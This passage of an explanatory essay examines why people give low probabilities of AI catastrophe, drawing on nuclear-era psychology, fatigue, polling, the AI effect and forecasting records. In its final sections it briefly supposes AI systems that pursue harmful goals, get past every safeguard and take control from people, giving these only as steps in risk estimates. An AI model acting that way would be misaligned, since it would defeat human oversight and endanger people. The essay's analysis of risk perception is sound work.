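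The only study of anything close to the strong warning had no comparison group. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about the book for 13 minutes, then discussed it for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report anonymous surveys from before and after. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. That assumption removes most of the problem with remedies, since hope of government action should not affect the answer.

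Respondents chose among seven ranges. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range in the second survey, six chose a lower one, and 54 chose the same one.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
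|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

If hearing about extinction frightened people into denial, newcomers would be the most likely to show it, since they had the least time to get used to the idea. None of the 15 newcomers lowered their estimates of the risk. Two experts did, but they had presumably heard the frightening part before. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have responded to points raised in the discussion, such as whether language models are easier to align with human values because they learn from human text.

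The audience was unusual, though. People who avoid thinking about extinction are unlikely to attend a lecture about it, and the typical estimate was already about 50 percent before Soares spoke. Soares was also one of the two authors, and listeners may have felt some pressure to agree with him even in an anonymous poll. Of the 129 people who filled in the first survey, 40 did not fill in the second. If 23 of them had lowered their estimates and the other 17 had not changed theirs, as many people would have lowered their estimates as raised them. Most of the 40 probably just left without bothering to answer, but some may have left early because they found the talk unbearable or unconvincing.

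## Numbing and fatigue after long exposure to threat

Soares's audience at Harvard spent about an hour on extinction, but most people hear warnings of disaster a little at a time over many years. After long exposure, a person might still believe the warnings but no longer feel anything about them, or might tire of the subject and stop listening. Neither change necessarily lowers the probability the person states.

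### Lifton's psychic numbing

In the early 1960s, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of the Hiroshima bomb. Many told him that, among the dead and dying, they could see what was happening but had soon stopped feeling anything. He called this psychic numbing, and in an interview on Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton* he defines it as a "diminished capacity or inclination to feel".

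Lifton then applied the idea to people who had never seen a nuclear explosion. In his account, Americans sensed after Hiroshima that such weapons might end the world, and the hydrogen bomb made that literally possible. They pushed this knowledge out of awareness but never entirely lost it. He thinks this makes the danger worse, because some fear of nuclear weapons is appropriate.

Lifton (1987) also blames officials and experts for encouraging people to stay calm. *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction* describes a panel that the United States government set up in 1956 to assess whether the public would support policies that risked nuclear war. The panel warned that stressing annihilation would make most people want to avoid such a war no matter what, and it recommended calm local discussions with fewer images of disaster. Officials showed little enthusiasm for the programme. Lifton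 believes people would have gone numb even without such efforts.

Psychologist Paul Slovic uses the phrase "psychic numbing" more narrowly than Lifton does. He means that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims and may even fade as it rises, so a reader can feel more for one named child than for a million people threatened by famine. This can happen to someone reading about a distant disaster for the first time, whereas Lifton was describing how people live with a threat to themselves and everything they know. Slovic's effect would make eight billion deaths feel hardly worse than eight million, but that feeling has no bearing on how likely either is.

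### What Americans said about nuclear war

Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies going back to 1945, most of them surveys of American adults. People asked to describe a nuclear war spoke of total destruction and mentioned ruined buildings more than dead or injured people, whereas survivors of Hiroshima talked almost entirely about human suffering. By 1983, about 70 percent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40 percent in the 1950s.

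Fiske concludes that people thought nuclear war fairly unlikely, but their answers depended on the question. In a 1983 Gallup poll about the next ten years, roughly a quarter called it very unlikely, a quarter fairly unlikely and a quarter fairly likely. When researchers asked about a lifetime instead, people in Pittsburgh put the chance at one in three on average, and people in Chicago at one in two. These answers are more consistent than they seem. If the risk is the same every year and a person has 40 years to live, a one-in-three lifetime chance means about a 10 percent chance in the next ten years, and a one-in-two lifetime chance means about 16 percent. Many people would call either fairly unlikely.

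Few of the people in Pittsburgh expected to survive a nuclear war, so they were in effect putting their chance of dying in one at about one in three. Yet most Americans seldom worried or even thought about nuclear war. In one survey, 77 percent supported a freeze on nuclear arms by both superpowers, but hardly anyone wrote to a politician, joined an organisation or signed a petition. Fiske compares the average citizen to a friend of hers who has a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer. The friend believes she can't change the odds, rarely worries and carries on as usual. Some people call her brave, and others say she is denying reality.

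Fiske was struck by how little most of these answers had changed in four decades. If long exposure to a threat steadily weakened people's beliefs about it, the surveys should have shown a marked decline. In the 1950s people put the chance of another world war at 50/50, somewhat higher than in the 1980s, but by the 1980s they were far more pessimistic about surviving one.

### Buried fear or little fear

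In *Scared stiff* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 1986), Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti tried to explain the public's inaction on nuclear war to peace activists. They argued that constant nuclear fear is intolerable, so people bury it, and that the effort of not feeling leaves them with less energy to act, although they acknowledged that the adults who did nothing admitted to little fear. They thought the common diagnosis of apathy, that people did not care because nuclear war felt remote and impersonal, had become implausible because nearly everyone by then knew how grave the danger was.

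Sandman and Valenti therefore advised against frightening speeches, which they expected to rouse the apathetic but make the numb more numb. A woman who has never thought about house fires may buy a smoke alarm after seeing pictures of a fire. If her house is already burning and she denies it, more pictures will only deepen her denial. Sandman and Valenti recommended appeals to anger, love and hope instead, but called this a wager because almost nobody had tested such messages on very frightened people.

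But if a calm answer counts as a sign of suppressed terror, no survey answer can count against the theory. Fiske warned that researchers who worry about nuclear war for a living can too easily assume that everyone else shares their worry but hides it. She also pointed out that staying calm and inactive is reasonable if people are right that their activism would change nothing. In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, Fiske (1987) adds that the gap between belief and action is not surprising, because people respond to other political issues in much the same way.

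The television film *The Day After*, a drama about the aftermath of a nuclear war, provided a rough test of whether people were numb to the threat or just rarely thought about it. It aired in November 1983, and researchers carried out dozens of studies of its effects. People thought about nuclear war more for several weeks, and some worried more. That fits Fiske's view that the subject was usually just not on their minds. If most people had been numb in Sandman and Valenti's sense, the film should have made them feel less. But people also reported more hopelessness, and the film was less frightening than activists had expected, so it may have been too weak to deepen anyone's numbness. It had essentially no effect on how likely people thought nuclear war was.

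### High numbers without distress

If a film can raise worry without changing how likely people judge an event to be, numbing might remove worry without changing that judgment. Someone who gives a 30 percent chance of nuclear war in a flat voice could be as numb as someone who says 1 percent. Giving a high estimate without worry resembles Cohen's implicatory denial.

The nuclear surveys include some people who are calm despite high estimates of the risk. Fiske describes preliminary work by Hamilton and colleagues that sorted people by their stance towards nuclear war, and other research on survivalists, who store food and build shelters.

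| Stance | View of nuclear war | Worry or anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Romanticists | Human goodness will prevent it | Little |
| Fatalists | Quite possible, and nobody can prevent it | Low |
| Deterrentists | Moderately probable | Some |
| Hedonists | Highly probable, so enjoy life now | Moderate |
| Survivalists | Fairly probable, but survivable | Little |

Stating a high probability of catastrophe without distress is weak evidence of numbing. Survivalists are calm because they expect to live through the war, and fatalists may see no use in worrying about something they can't prevent.

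The simplified formula from the economists' models, *q* = *p* − *D*/*k*, implies that numbing should push a stated probability up. In the earlier example with *k* = 5, dread lowered an estimate from 10 percent to 2. If the same person goes numb and *D* falls from 0.4 to 0.1, a comforting belief brings less relief and the estimate rises to 8 percent. Going numb and lowering the estimate are both ways of escaping dread, so someone who has done one has less need of the other. The affect heuristic implies the opposite. If people judge a danger partly by how it makes them feel, someone who no longer feels dread will think the danger smaller. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would have to measure both dread and stated probabilities in the same people for years.

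Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27 percent said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, left AI off their list. Some of them may be numb to the threat. Others may have chosen issues they think politicians can do something about, or may have been thinking of extinction centuries from now. A voter can also care about extinction and still find two other problems more urgent, so the poll doesn't establish that these voters "don't care", as the title claims.

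In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, brings up the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill everybody, and says he can do nothing to control AI. He worries most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He is much like Fiske's average citizen, and nothing he says suggests that he is hiding terror.

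### Tired of warnings

Apocalypse fatigue is disengagement after repeated exposure to warnings of disaster. Numbing can happen sooner, even the first time a person grasps a threat. Climate burnout, a related idea, usually means the exhaustion of people who have long worried about climate change or campaigned against it. A burnt-out campaigner may withdraw completely and still think disaster likely, since that belief helped wear her out.

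Peace activists noticed something like fatigue in the 1980s. The paediatrician Helen Caldicott gave speeches describing what a nuclear warhead would do to the place where her listeners were sitting, and so many activists copied her that insiders called the speech the "bombing run". Sandman and Valenti quote the director of Physicians for Social Responsibility, who said in 1984 that its time had passed. She realized this when someone interrupted the speech one evening to say that they knew all that and to ask what they could do. That person apparently still believed in the danger and was tired only of hearing about it without a remedy.

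Many people are tired of hearing about AI, but that is different from being tired of warnings about it. Talker Research (2026) polled 2,000 American adults and found that 54 percent were getting tired of hearing about AI. Forty percent viewed AI positively and 30 percent negatively, and 29 percent felt that social media or their workplace was pushing it on them. Someone sick of chatbot advertisements would report being tired of hearing about AI as readily as someone sick of hearing about extinction.

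To show that fatigue lowers estimates, researchers would have to ask the same people for a probability several times and record how many warnings they had heard in between. Polls usually report only percentages for a whole sample, which can hide opposite changes in different people. Panels that keep the same members would allow such a study. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a panel survey that asked the same core questions about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, with about 1,300 Americans each time.

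Research on nuclear attitudes is also poorly suited to tracking people over time. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026, *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*) searched for research since the end of the Cold War and found 256 suitable articles, but only some signs that the field was developing beyond scattered, one-off studies.

Changes in climate attitudes don't clearly support the idea of fatigue either. Norwegians grew less worried about climate change in the 1990s, as fatigue would predict, but the Lloyd's Register Foundation's poll found record worldwide concern after two more decades of warnings.

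### Concern about AI since 2021

In most recent polls, Americans' concern about AI has held steady or risen, whereas it should be falling if they were tiring of warnings. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) contains the longest series, from the Pew Research Center. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since then, most recently in June 2026.

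Other pollsters found rising concern. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 73 percent were worried about the growing use of AI, up from 68 percent in 2023. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll described in Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55 percent said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year.

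Gallup reports that attitudes to AI improved for two years before Americans cooled towards it in 2026. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly four in ten think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Fatigue could explain the improvement, but so could people finding the tools useful, and fatigue can't explain the reversal.

Most of these questions concern AI in general or its effects on daily life. YouGov asked about the end of the human race and found that concern had risen since March 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was released on 30 September, after new warnings about rogue AI agents. It reports that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily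 lives, little changed from March, so the warnings did not noticeably change that expectation.

None of these figures is a stated probability. Someone who gives extinction a 2 percent chance can reasonably be very concerned about it. In an October poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That is less than half the share who told Quinnipiac they were concerned, and the different wording may account for much of the gap.

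People have also been acting on their dislike of AI. *An AI hate wave is here* (Axios, 2026) reports that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid resistance from local communities. Residents may have been thinking of noise or electricity prices rather than extinction, but they were not numb.

Warnings of extinction can still attract attention after years of repetition. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls the debate that followed "frenzied", and notes that Coxon was repeating claims others had made for years, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom in a 2014 book. An audience worn out by such claims would probably have ignored him. The old claims may have seemed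 new because he had worked in the industry, and the article suggests that growing unease about AI had prepared the public to react.

### When predicted disasters do not arrive

If concern about AI falls in the coming years, fatigue will be only one possible explanation. People also have good reason to lower their estimate of a risk when a predicted disaster does not happen. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compares current warnings with older ones, such as the political scientist Hans Morgenthau's 1979 statement that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear third world war.

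A reader in 1979 might have thought it equally likely that Morgenthau was right and the risk of nuclear war was 10 percent a year, or that the risk was practically zero. She would have put the risk for the next year at 5 percent. After ten years without a nuclear war she should have lowered her estimate to 2.6 percent, and after twenty years to 1.1 percent. It would have fallen by more than three-quarters without any boredom, numbness or fear.

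How much years without an AI catastrophe should reassure people depends on what the warnings predicted. A forecast that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2025 has failed. A forecast about systems far more capable than today's has not been tested, so a year without a catastrophe is little evidence against it, although a string of failed forecasts is some reason to trust the forecasters less. To distinguish learning from fatigue, a researcher could ask people how likely a catastrophe is in the next year and how likely it is once such systems exist. Someone who has learned from the uneventful years should have lowered the first answer much more than the second, while someone who is tired of the subject has no particular reason to treat the two questions differently.

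## Underrating machines to protect human distinctiveness

People can also keep their stated probability of an AI catastrophe low by doubting that machines able to cause one will ever exist. The mathematician Alan Turing described a fearful version of this doubt in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he answered objections to the idea that machines could think. In what he called the "heads in the sand" objection, people reason that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences and conclude, "Let us hope and believe that they cannot do so."

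Turing thought that most people who consider whether machines can think are affected by a wish to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, though they seldom say so openly. The fear he described was of losing that position to a thinking machine, not of dying. He expected the feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, because they value the power of thinking more than others do. He did not try to refute the objection based on this feeling, and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate. He gave no evidence that anyone's doubts about thinking machines came from it.

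Later in the same paper, he explained how people could doubt machines without having a motive to do so. A man has seen thousands of machines, all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other. He concludes that all machines must be like that, much as English children who have never travelled may decide that everybody speaks English. He is wrong because his sample is poor, and he could be cheerful about the prospect of thinking machines.

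### How a doubt about machines becomes a low figure

Most warnings of an AI catastrophe involve highly capable AI. If we ignore catastrophes from weaker systems, the probability of catastrophe is the chance that highly capable AI arrives multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does.

| Chance of highly capable AI | Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
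| 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 90% | 2.2% | 2% |
| 45% | 5% | 2.25% |

The people in the first two rows agree about how dangerous such AI would be, but one gives a figure more than four times the other's. Someone who wants to get from 9 percent to 2 can therefore accept the arguments about danger and doubt that machines will become that capable. He can also halve both the chance of such AI and the chance that it causes a catastrophe, as in the last row, and get nearly the same figure without saying anything that sounds extreme.

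A survey that asks only for the overall chance of catastrophe doesn't separate the two doubts. If it also asked how likely a catastrophe would be once AI could do nearly all human work, the person in the second row would say 10 percent. His overall estimate should then rise as machines improve. If he comes to accept a 90 percent chance of highly capable AI but still puts the overall chance at 2 percent, he must have lowered his estimate of the chance of catastrophe given such AI from 10 percent to about 2.2 percent, and he should be able to explain why.

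### The AI effect

Observers of AI have long complained that people stop counting a task as intelligence once a machine can do it, a habit known as the AI effect. Turing noticed an early form of it, writing that people are unimpressed when told how a machine could do something supposedly beyond it, because they think a mechanical method must be "really rather base". *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that people responded the same way to recent advances, telling the Stanford psychologist Benoît Monin that a new system was not really intelligent and was only mimicking and matching patterns, although humans also learn by imitation.

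Sometimes, though, people are right to drop a test because it turns out to be a bad one. Suppose that in 1990 a woman gives a 20 percent chance that machines will match general human ability in her lifetime. She thinks a computer is three times as likely to beat the world chess champion if such machines are on the way as if they are not. When IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov in 1997, her estimate should rise to 43 percent. Then she learns that Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second and can only play chess. She decides that such a program was just as likely to win whether or not general ability was on the way, so she returns to 20 percent.

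She has revised honestly, because she can say what she thought the test measured and why it did not measure that. She has no reason to go below 20 percent, since learning that a test was uninformative only cancels what she had concluded from it. If she then discards tests of translation, drawing and essay writing, each after a machine passes it, she should start to suspect that she is bad at guessing what machines cannot do. That is a reason to raise her forecast, even if she was right that none of the tests measured intelligence.

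The AI effect is about what people call intelligence, whereas a low probability of catastrophe is a claim about what machines will be able to do. Someone can insist that a program only matches patterns and still expect it to break into a power company's network. Denying that the program is really intelligent lowers his estimate only if he goes on to conclude that it is not really capable.

### Experiments on human distinctiveness

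Monin and Erik Santoro used the name "AI effect" for something slightly different, a change in people's ideas about being human. As Simmons describes, they listed 20 human attributes, ten that AI shares to some degree, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour and being moral. About 800 people read an article on either the AI revolution or trees and then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher than those who had read about trees. Santoro and Monin had expected them to rate logic and language lower, but they did not.

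In their own account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the two researchers report four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, some of whom read about AI while others read about something else or nothing. They ran the experiments in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. The results are consistent with people wanting to stay distinct from machines. But a person who now cares more about humour than about logic may do so because she accepts that machines are good at logic, in which case she is not underrating them.

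A preliminary survey provides more suggestive evidence. To check that their two lists of attributes made sense, the researchers asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each one. Respondents rated humans as more capable of all 20, including doing computations and remembering things, which computers have done better than people for decades. Perhaps they took "capable" to include understanding what a calculation is for. The researchers had not frightened them beforehand, so their answers do not show that a threat lowers ratings of machines.

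How much people value art also depends on who they think made it. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,708 participants, who liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as made by AI. They also saw it as less creative and felt less awe, and the effect was stronger among those who believed that only humans can be creative. Millet and colleagues conclude that people were defending a worldview in which creativity belongs to humans.

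However, people can prefer human art without misjudging machines. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports that, in studies over about two years, readers rated creative writing lower when they knew AI had helped produce it, because it seemed less authentic. A collector who learns that her painting is a forgery likewise likes it less, without misjudging the forger's skill. Authenticity depends on where a work comes from, so someone can care about it and still expect machines to write superbly.

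Judgments of human work may shift too. In the experiment in *Moving the Goal Posts*, people who had first rated a sculpture made by AI gave more weight to criteria that apply less to AI when they then rated one made by a person. The paper also reports a similar shift among users of Reddit art forums and Artnet critics after ChatGPT's release.

Reich and Teeny (2025), in work with 6,801 participants, found that people felt more confident in their own abilities after seeing creative work they believed was made by AI than after seeing the same work credited to a human peer. They may have regarded AI as a weak competitor. *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) reports ten studies of people who see relations between humans and AI as zero-sum, so that any gain for machines is a loss for humans. This belief made AI seem more threatening to human identity, and one defensive response was to deny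 the machine's competence. The response was stronger when AI was superior to people and weaker when the task was dangerous, perhaps because people are more willing to leave dangerous work to machines.

Wang's result is the closest thing to evidence for Turing's suspicion. It comes from a conference poster abstract that gives no sample or effect sizes, so it cannot show whether the denial is large enough to matter for a forecast. By contrast, *AI-induced dehumanization* found that contact with AI systems that had social and emotional skills led people to see humans as less human and then to treat employees worse.

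### Producers who expected to beat the AI

Unlike these experiments, *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared people's expectations of a machine with what it could do, using a market for simple computer games. Participants designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, and buyers' willingness to pay determined what the designers earned. Another AI system redesigned the same games on its own, in a single attempt and without testing the result. The researchers paid designers for accurately predicting what buyers would pay for the designers' games and for the AI's versions.

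Amateurs expected the AI's games to sell for 9 cents less than their own, and professionals from creative industries expected 17 cents less. In the first study, however, buyers were willing to pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. Buyers valued the professionals' games 0.16 standard deviations below the AI's. In a random pairing of a professional's game with one of the AI's, buyers would value the AI's more highly about 55 percent of the time.

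The professionals had some reason for confidence, since buyers rated their games above the amateurs'. They still overestimated themselves by more than the amateurs did, as Turing's remark about intellectuals would suggest. But a designer who expects to beat the AI may simply overrate his own game, and he might be just as sure of beating another designer. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that this may explain part of the error.

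The designers also changed their minds quickly. After reading the AI's idea for a game, but before playing it, they predicted that it would do better than their own. If they had needed to believe in human superiority, they could have found fault with the idea. Their initial underrating of the AI looks more like ignorance of what it could do, which a single example corrected.

Buyers showed no sign of the bias that Millet and colleagues found. They valued the AI's games 6.8 cents higher when they weren't told who had designed the games and 6.0 cents higher when they were, and the gap between those two figures could easily be chance. They were spending money on a minute's entertainment, and people may care less about who made a game than about who made a painting.

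People can also overestimate how useful AI will be, so it would be a mistake to write as though the public always underrates it. Participants in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction (2026)* underestimated by almost a minute how long various tasks would take with AI help, but their predictions for working alone were accurate to within a few seconds.

### Death reminders and the wish to be unique

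Terror management theory offers a deeper reason for defending human distinctiveness, which is that animals die and people would rather think of themselves as more than animals. *I am not an animal* (Goldenberg et al., 2001) tested this. People who had written about their own death rated an essay claiming that humans are unique more favourably than people who had written about dental pain did. The difference was 1.13 standard deviations, which is very large, but the two groups had only 20 people in total.

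In *Are we truly special and unique?*, Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with 128 psychology students in Barcelona. On a nine-point scale, the students who had written about death rated the essay 5.84 on average, and the others rated it 5.67. The difference was 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.26 to 0.44. This rules out an effect close to the original, but not a modest one.

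Reviewers suggested that Spaniards might care less about being unique, or fear death less, than Americans do. The researchers thought this unlikely, because their students rated the essay almost exactly as the original control group had. They did not call the original result a false positive, and they conceded that they had not registered their plan before analysing the data.

Participants in both experiments read nothing about machines. Fear of death might lead people to underrate AI if it made them defend human uniqueness, but there is now little evidence that it makes them do so. Turing's suspicion does not depend on this effect, because people could resent a rival to human intelligence without thinking about death.

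### Forecasts of AI progress that proved too low

Forecasts with a deadline show whether people have underrated machines. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked some of the forecasts from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6 percent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached it in July 2025. Both groups had also underestimated progress on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In 2026, the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

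A forecaster who gives 2.3 percent to many unrelated events should expect about one in 43 of them to happen, so one miss proves little. Several misses in the same direction look worse, but they may share a cause. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three AI milestones a 10 percent chance and all three happen. That is a one-in-a-thousand surprise if the milestones were independent, but closer to one in ten if all three depended on companies spending far more on training than anyone foresaw. In the second case, she made one mistake instead of three.

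People have also overestimated AI. Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30 percent of the time after five minutes of questioning. The University of Reading did not announce the first such success until 2014, for the chatbot Eugene Goostman, and critics disputed it. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Anyone who remembered these predictions in 2022 had good reason to discount new ones.

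Superforecasters also tend to start from how fast things have changed in the past, which works well on most questions and badly when a trend speeds up. Turing described a similar habit in a man who has seen thousands of machines and draws general conclusions about machines from them. The tournament shows that people with no evident need for comfort can underrate machines by a wide margin. A reader should therefore raise a capability estimate that rests on the same reasoning, but can't infer from the error why anyone held that estimate.

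### Doubts that come with reasons

Some prominent sceptics of current AI give arguments that others can examine. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models are unreliable because they state falsehoods confidently and fail on cases unlike those in their training data, and that making them larger will not fix this. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that a system trained mainly on text lacks a model of the physical world and cannot plan properly.

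LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as a language model writes, because each word depends on the words before it. If every step has a 1 percent chance of taking the answer off course, an answer of 100 steps stays on course only 37 percent of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). The argument's weak point is its assumption that a model never corrects an error. If the model corrects nine errors in ten, the chance of success rises to about 90 percent. The dispute is then about how well models correct themselves, which researchers can measure.

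Neither LeCun nor Marcus claims that machines can never match people. LeCun expects them to surpass human intelligence eventually, with a different design, and Marcus favours systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules. Either position would do little for someone who wanted to protect human superiority. Their doubts are also mostly about when highly capable AI will arrive. If LeCun is right, it may take longer, which lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035 much more than the chance that one ever happens.

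Marcus has also said in advance what would prove him wrong. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on five things that AI would not be able to do by 2029, including watching a film and explaining accurately what is going on, and cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen. If AI does them, he will have lost by a test he chose himself and cannot easily dismiss. He also asked the United States Senate in 2023 for stronger oversight of AI, partly because he thinks unreliable systems are dangerous, so people who doubt AI's abilities can still worry about its risks.

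If either man turns out to have set the limits of language models too low, that alone won't reveal his motives, just as Hinton's error about radiologists doesn't show that he was hoping to replace them. Comparing forecasts across fields would be more informative. If pride distorts forecasts, specialists should have underestimated progress in their own fields more than outsiders did. Mathematicians, for example, should have underestimated progress in mathematics more than biologists did. Researchers could look for this pattern in past forecasts, but they would have to allow for what specialists know, since a mathematician may doubt that a machine can find a proof because she is proud of finding proofs herself or because she knows how hard it is.

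## Who gives low AI catastrophe figures, and the competing explanations

LeCun, who is sceptical of language models, puts the probability of catastrophe below 1 percent, one of the lowest figures from any prominent AI researcher. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Hinton and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano at about 50 percent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at almost 100 percent. There is no standard method for estimating p(doom), as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, and "doom" may mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation.

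### The figures by group

The audience at Kestin and Soares's 2026 Harvard event gave much higher answers than AI researchers had given to nearly the same question in 2023, probably because worried people are more likely to attend such a talk. In a 2025 interview reported by Fortune, Hinton gave an estimate that he called a "wild guess". *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the figures from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

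| Who | Year | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard audience, before the talk | 2026 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | Median in the 40–60% range |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2025 | AI takes control away from people | 10–20% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, average 16.2% |
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction due to AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
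| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction due to AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |

At least half of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the probability of catastrophe at 5 percent or less, so low figures are common among people who know the technology well. Pollsters seldom ask the public for a percentage, so the third of Americans in the ABC News poll who saw a high risk of extinction may have had very different numbers in mind.

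The tournament brought together 169 people and rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. The experts gave higher figures for every extinction risk, including nuclear and biological weapons, but the gap was widest for AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate on them, so their records give little reason to trust one group's long-term figure over the other's.

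### The case for a low figure

In 2023, the institute ran a follow-up project in which sceptics and worried participants wrote down their reasons. Many of the sceptics pointed out that people have lived through ice ages, plagues and world wars, and that no technology has yet come close to wiping them out. The world usually changes slowly, and forecasters who assume that it will continue to do so are usually right. The worried participants pointed instead to the many large mammals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. A person need not be afraid to find either comparison more apt.

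Sceptics also argued that killing everybody is extremely hard. If a catastrophe killed 99.99 percent of people, about 800,000 would survive, many of them in remote places, and their descendants could rebuild. An AI system might have no reason to hunt down the survivors.

Another argument is that catastrophe requires several things to go wrong. Someone has to build an AI system far more capable than people, its goals have to be incompatible with human survival, it has to get past every safeguard, and so on. If there are five such steps, and each has a 30 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 0.24 percent.

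Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun for work on neural networks, also multiplies steps, but he allows for more than one route to disaster. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives the formula

*P*(A) × (1 − (1 − *P*(B)) × (1 − *P*(C))) × (1 − *P*(D)).

Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that dangerous AI exists, a 10 percent chance that somebody deliberately uses it for harm, a 10 percent chance that it comes to pursue harmful goals without anybody intending it, and a 90 percent chance that existing defences hold. The risk of catastrophe is then 1.7 percent, compared with 0.9 percent if unintended harmful goals were the only route. If defences would hold only half the time, the risk rises to 8.6 percent. Sceptics and worriers can therefore agree on the method and get very different results, mainly because they disagree about how well people would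 defend themselves.

Sceptics expect dangers to become apparent while people still have time to respond. One complained that AI experts undervalue safeguards that are very good but imperfect. The worried participants replied that companies and countries racing for an advantage will neglect even simple precautions.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise production around it. They expect AI to spread through the economy only as fast as institutions can change, which gives people time to decide what to hand over to it.

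A calm person who accepts these arguments can arrive at 1 percent or much less. The same arguments also give a frightened person the justification that, in Kunda's account, she needs before she can sincerely believe a comforting figure.

### Eight weeks with the opposing case

If people give low figures because they have avoided the frightening arguments, their figures should rise once they work through those arguments. The institute's follow-up project, run in April and May 2023, comes closest to testing this.

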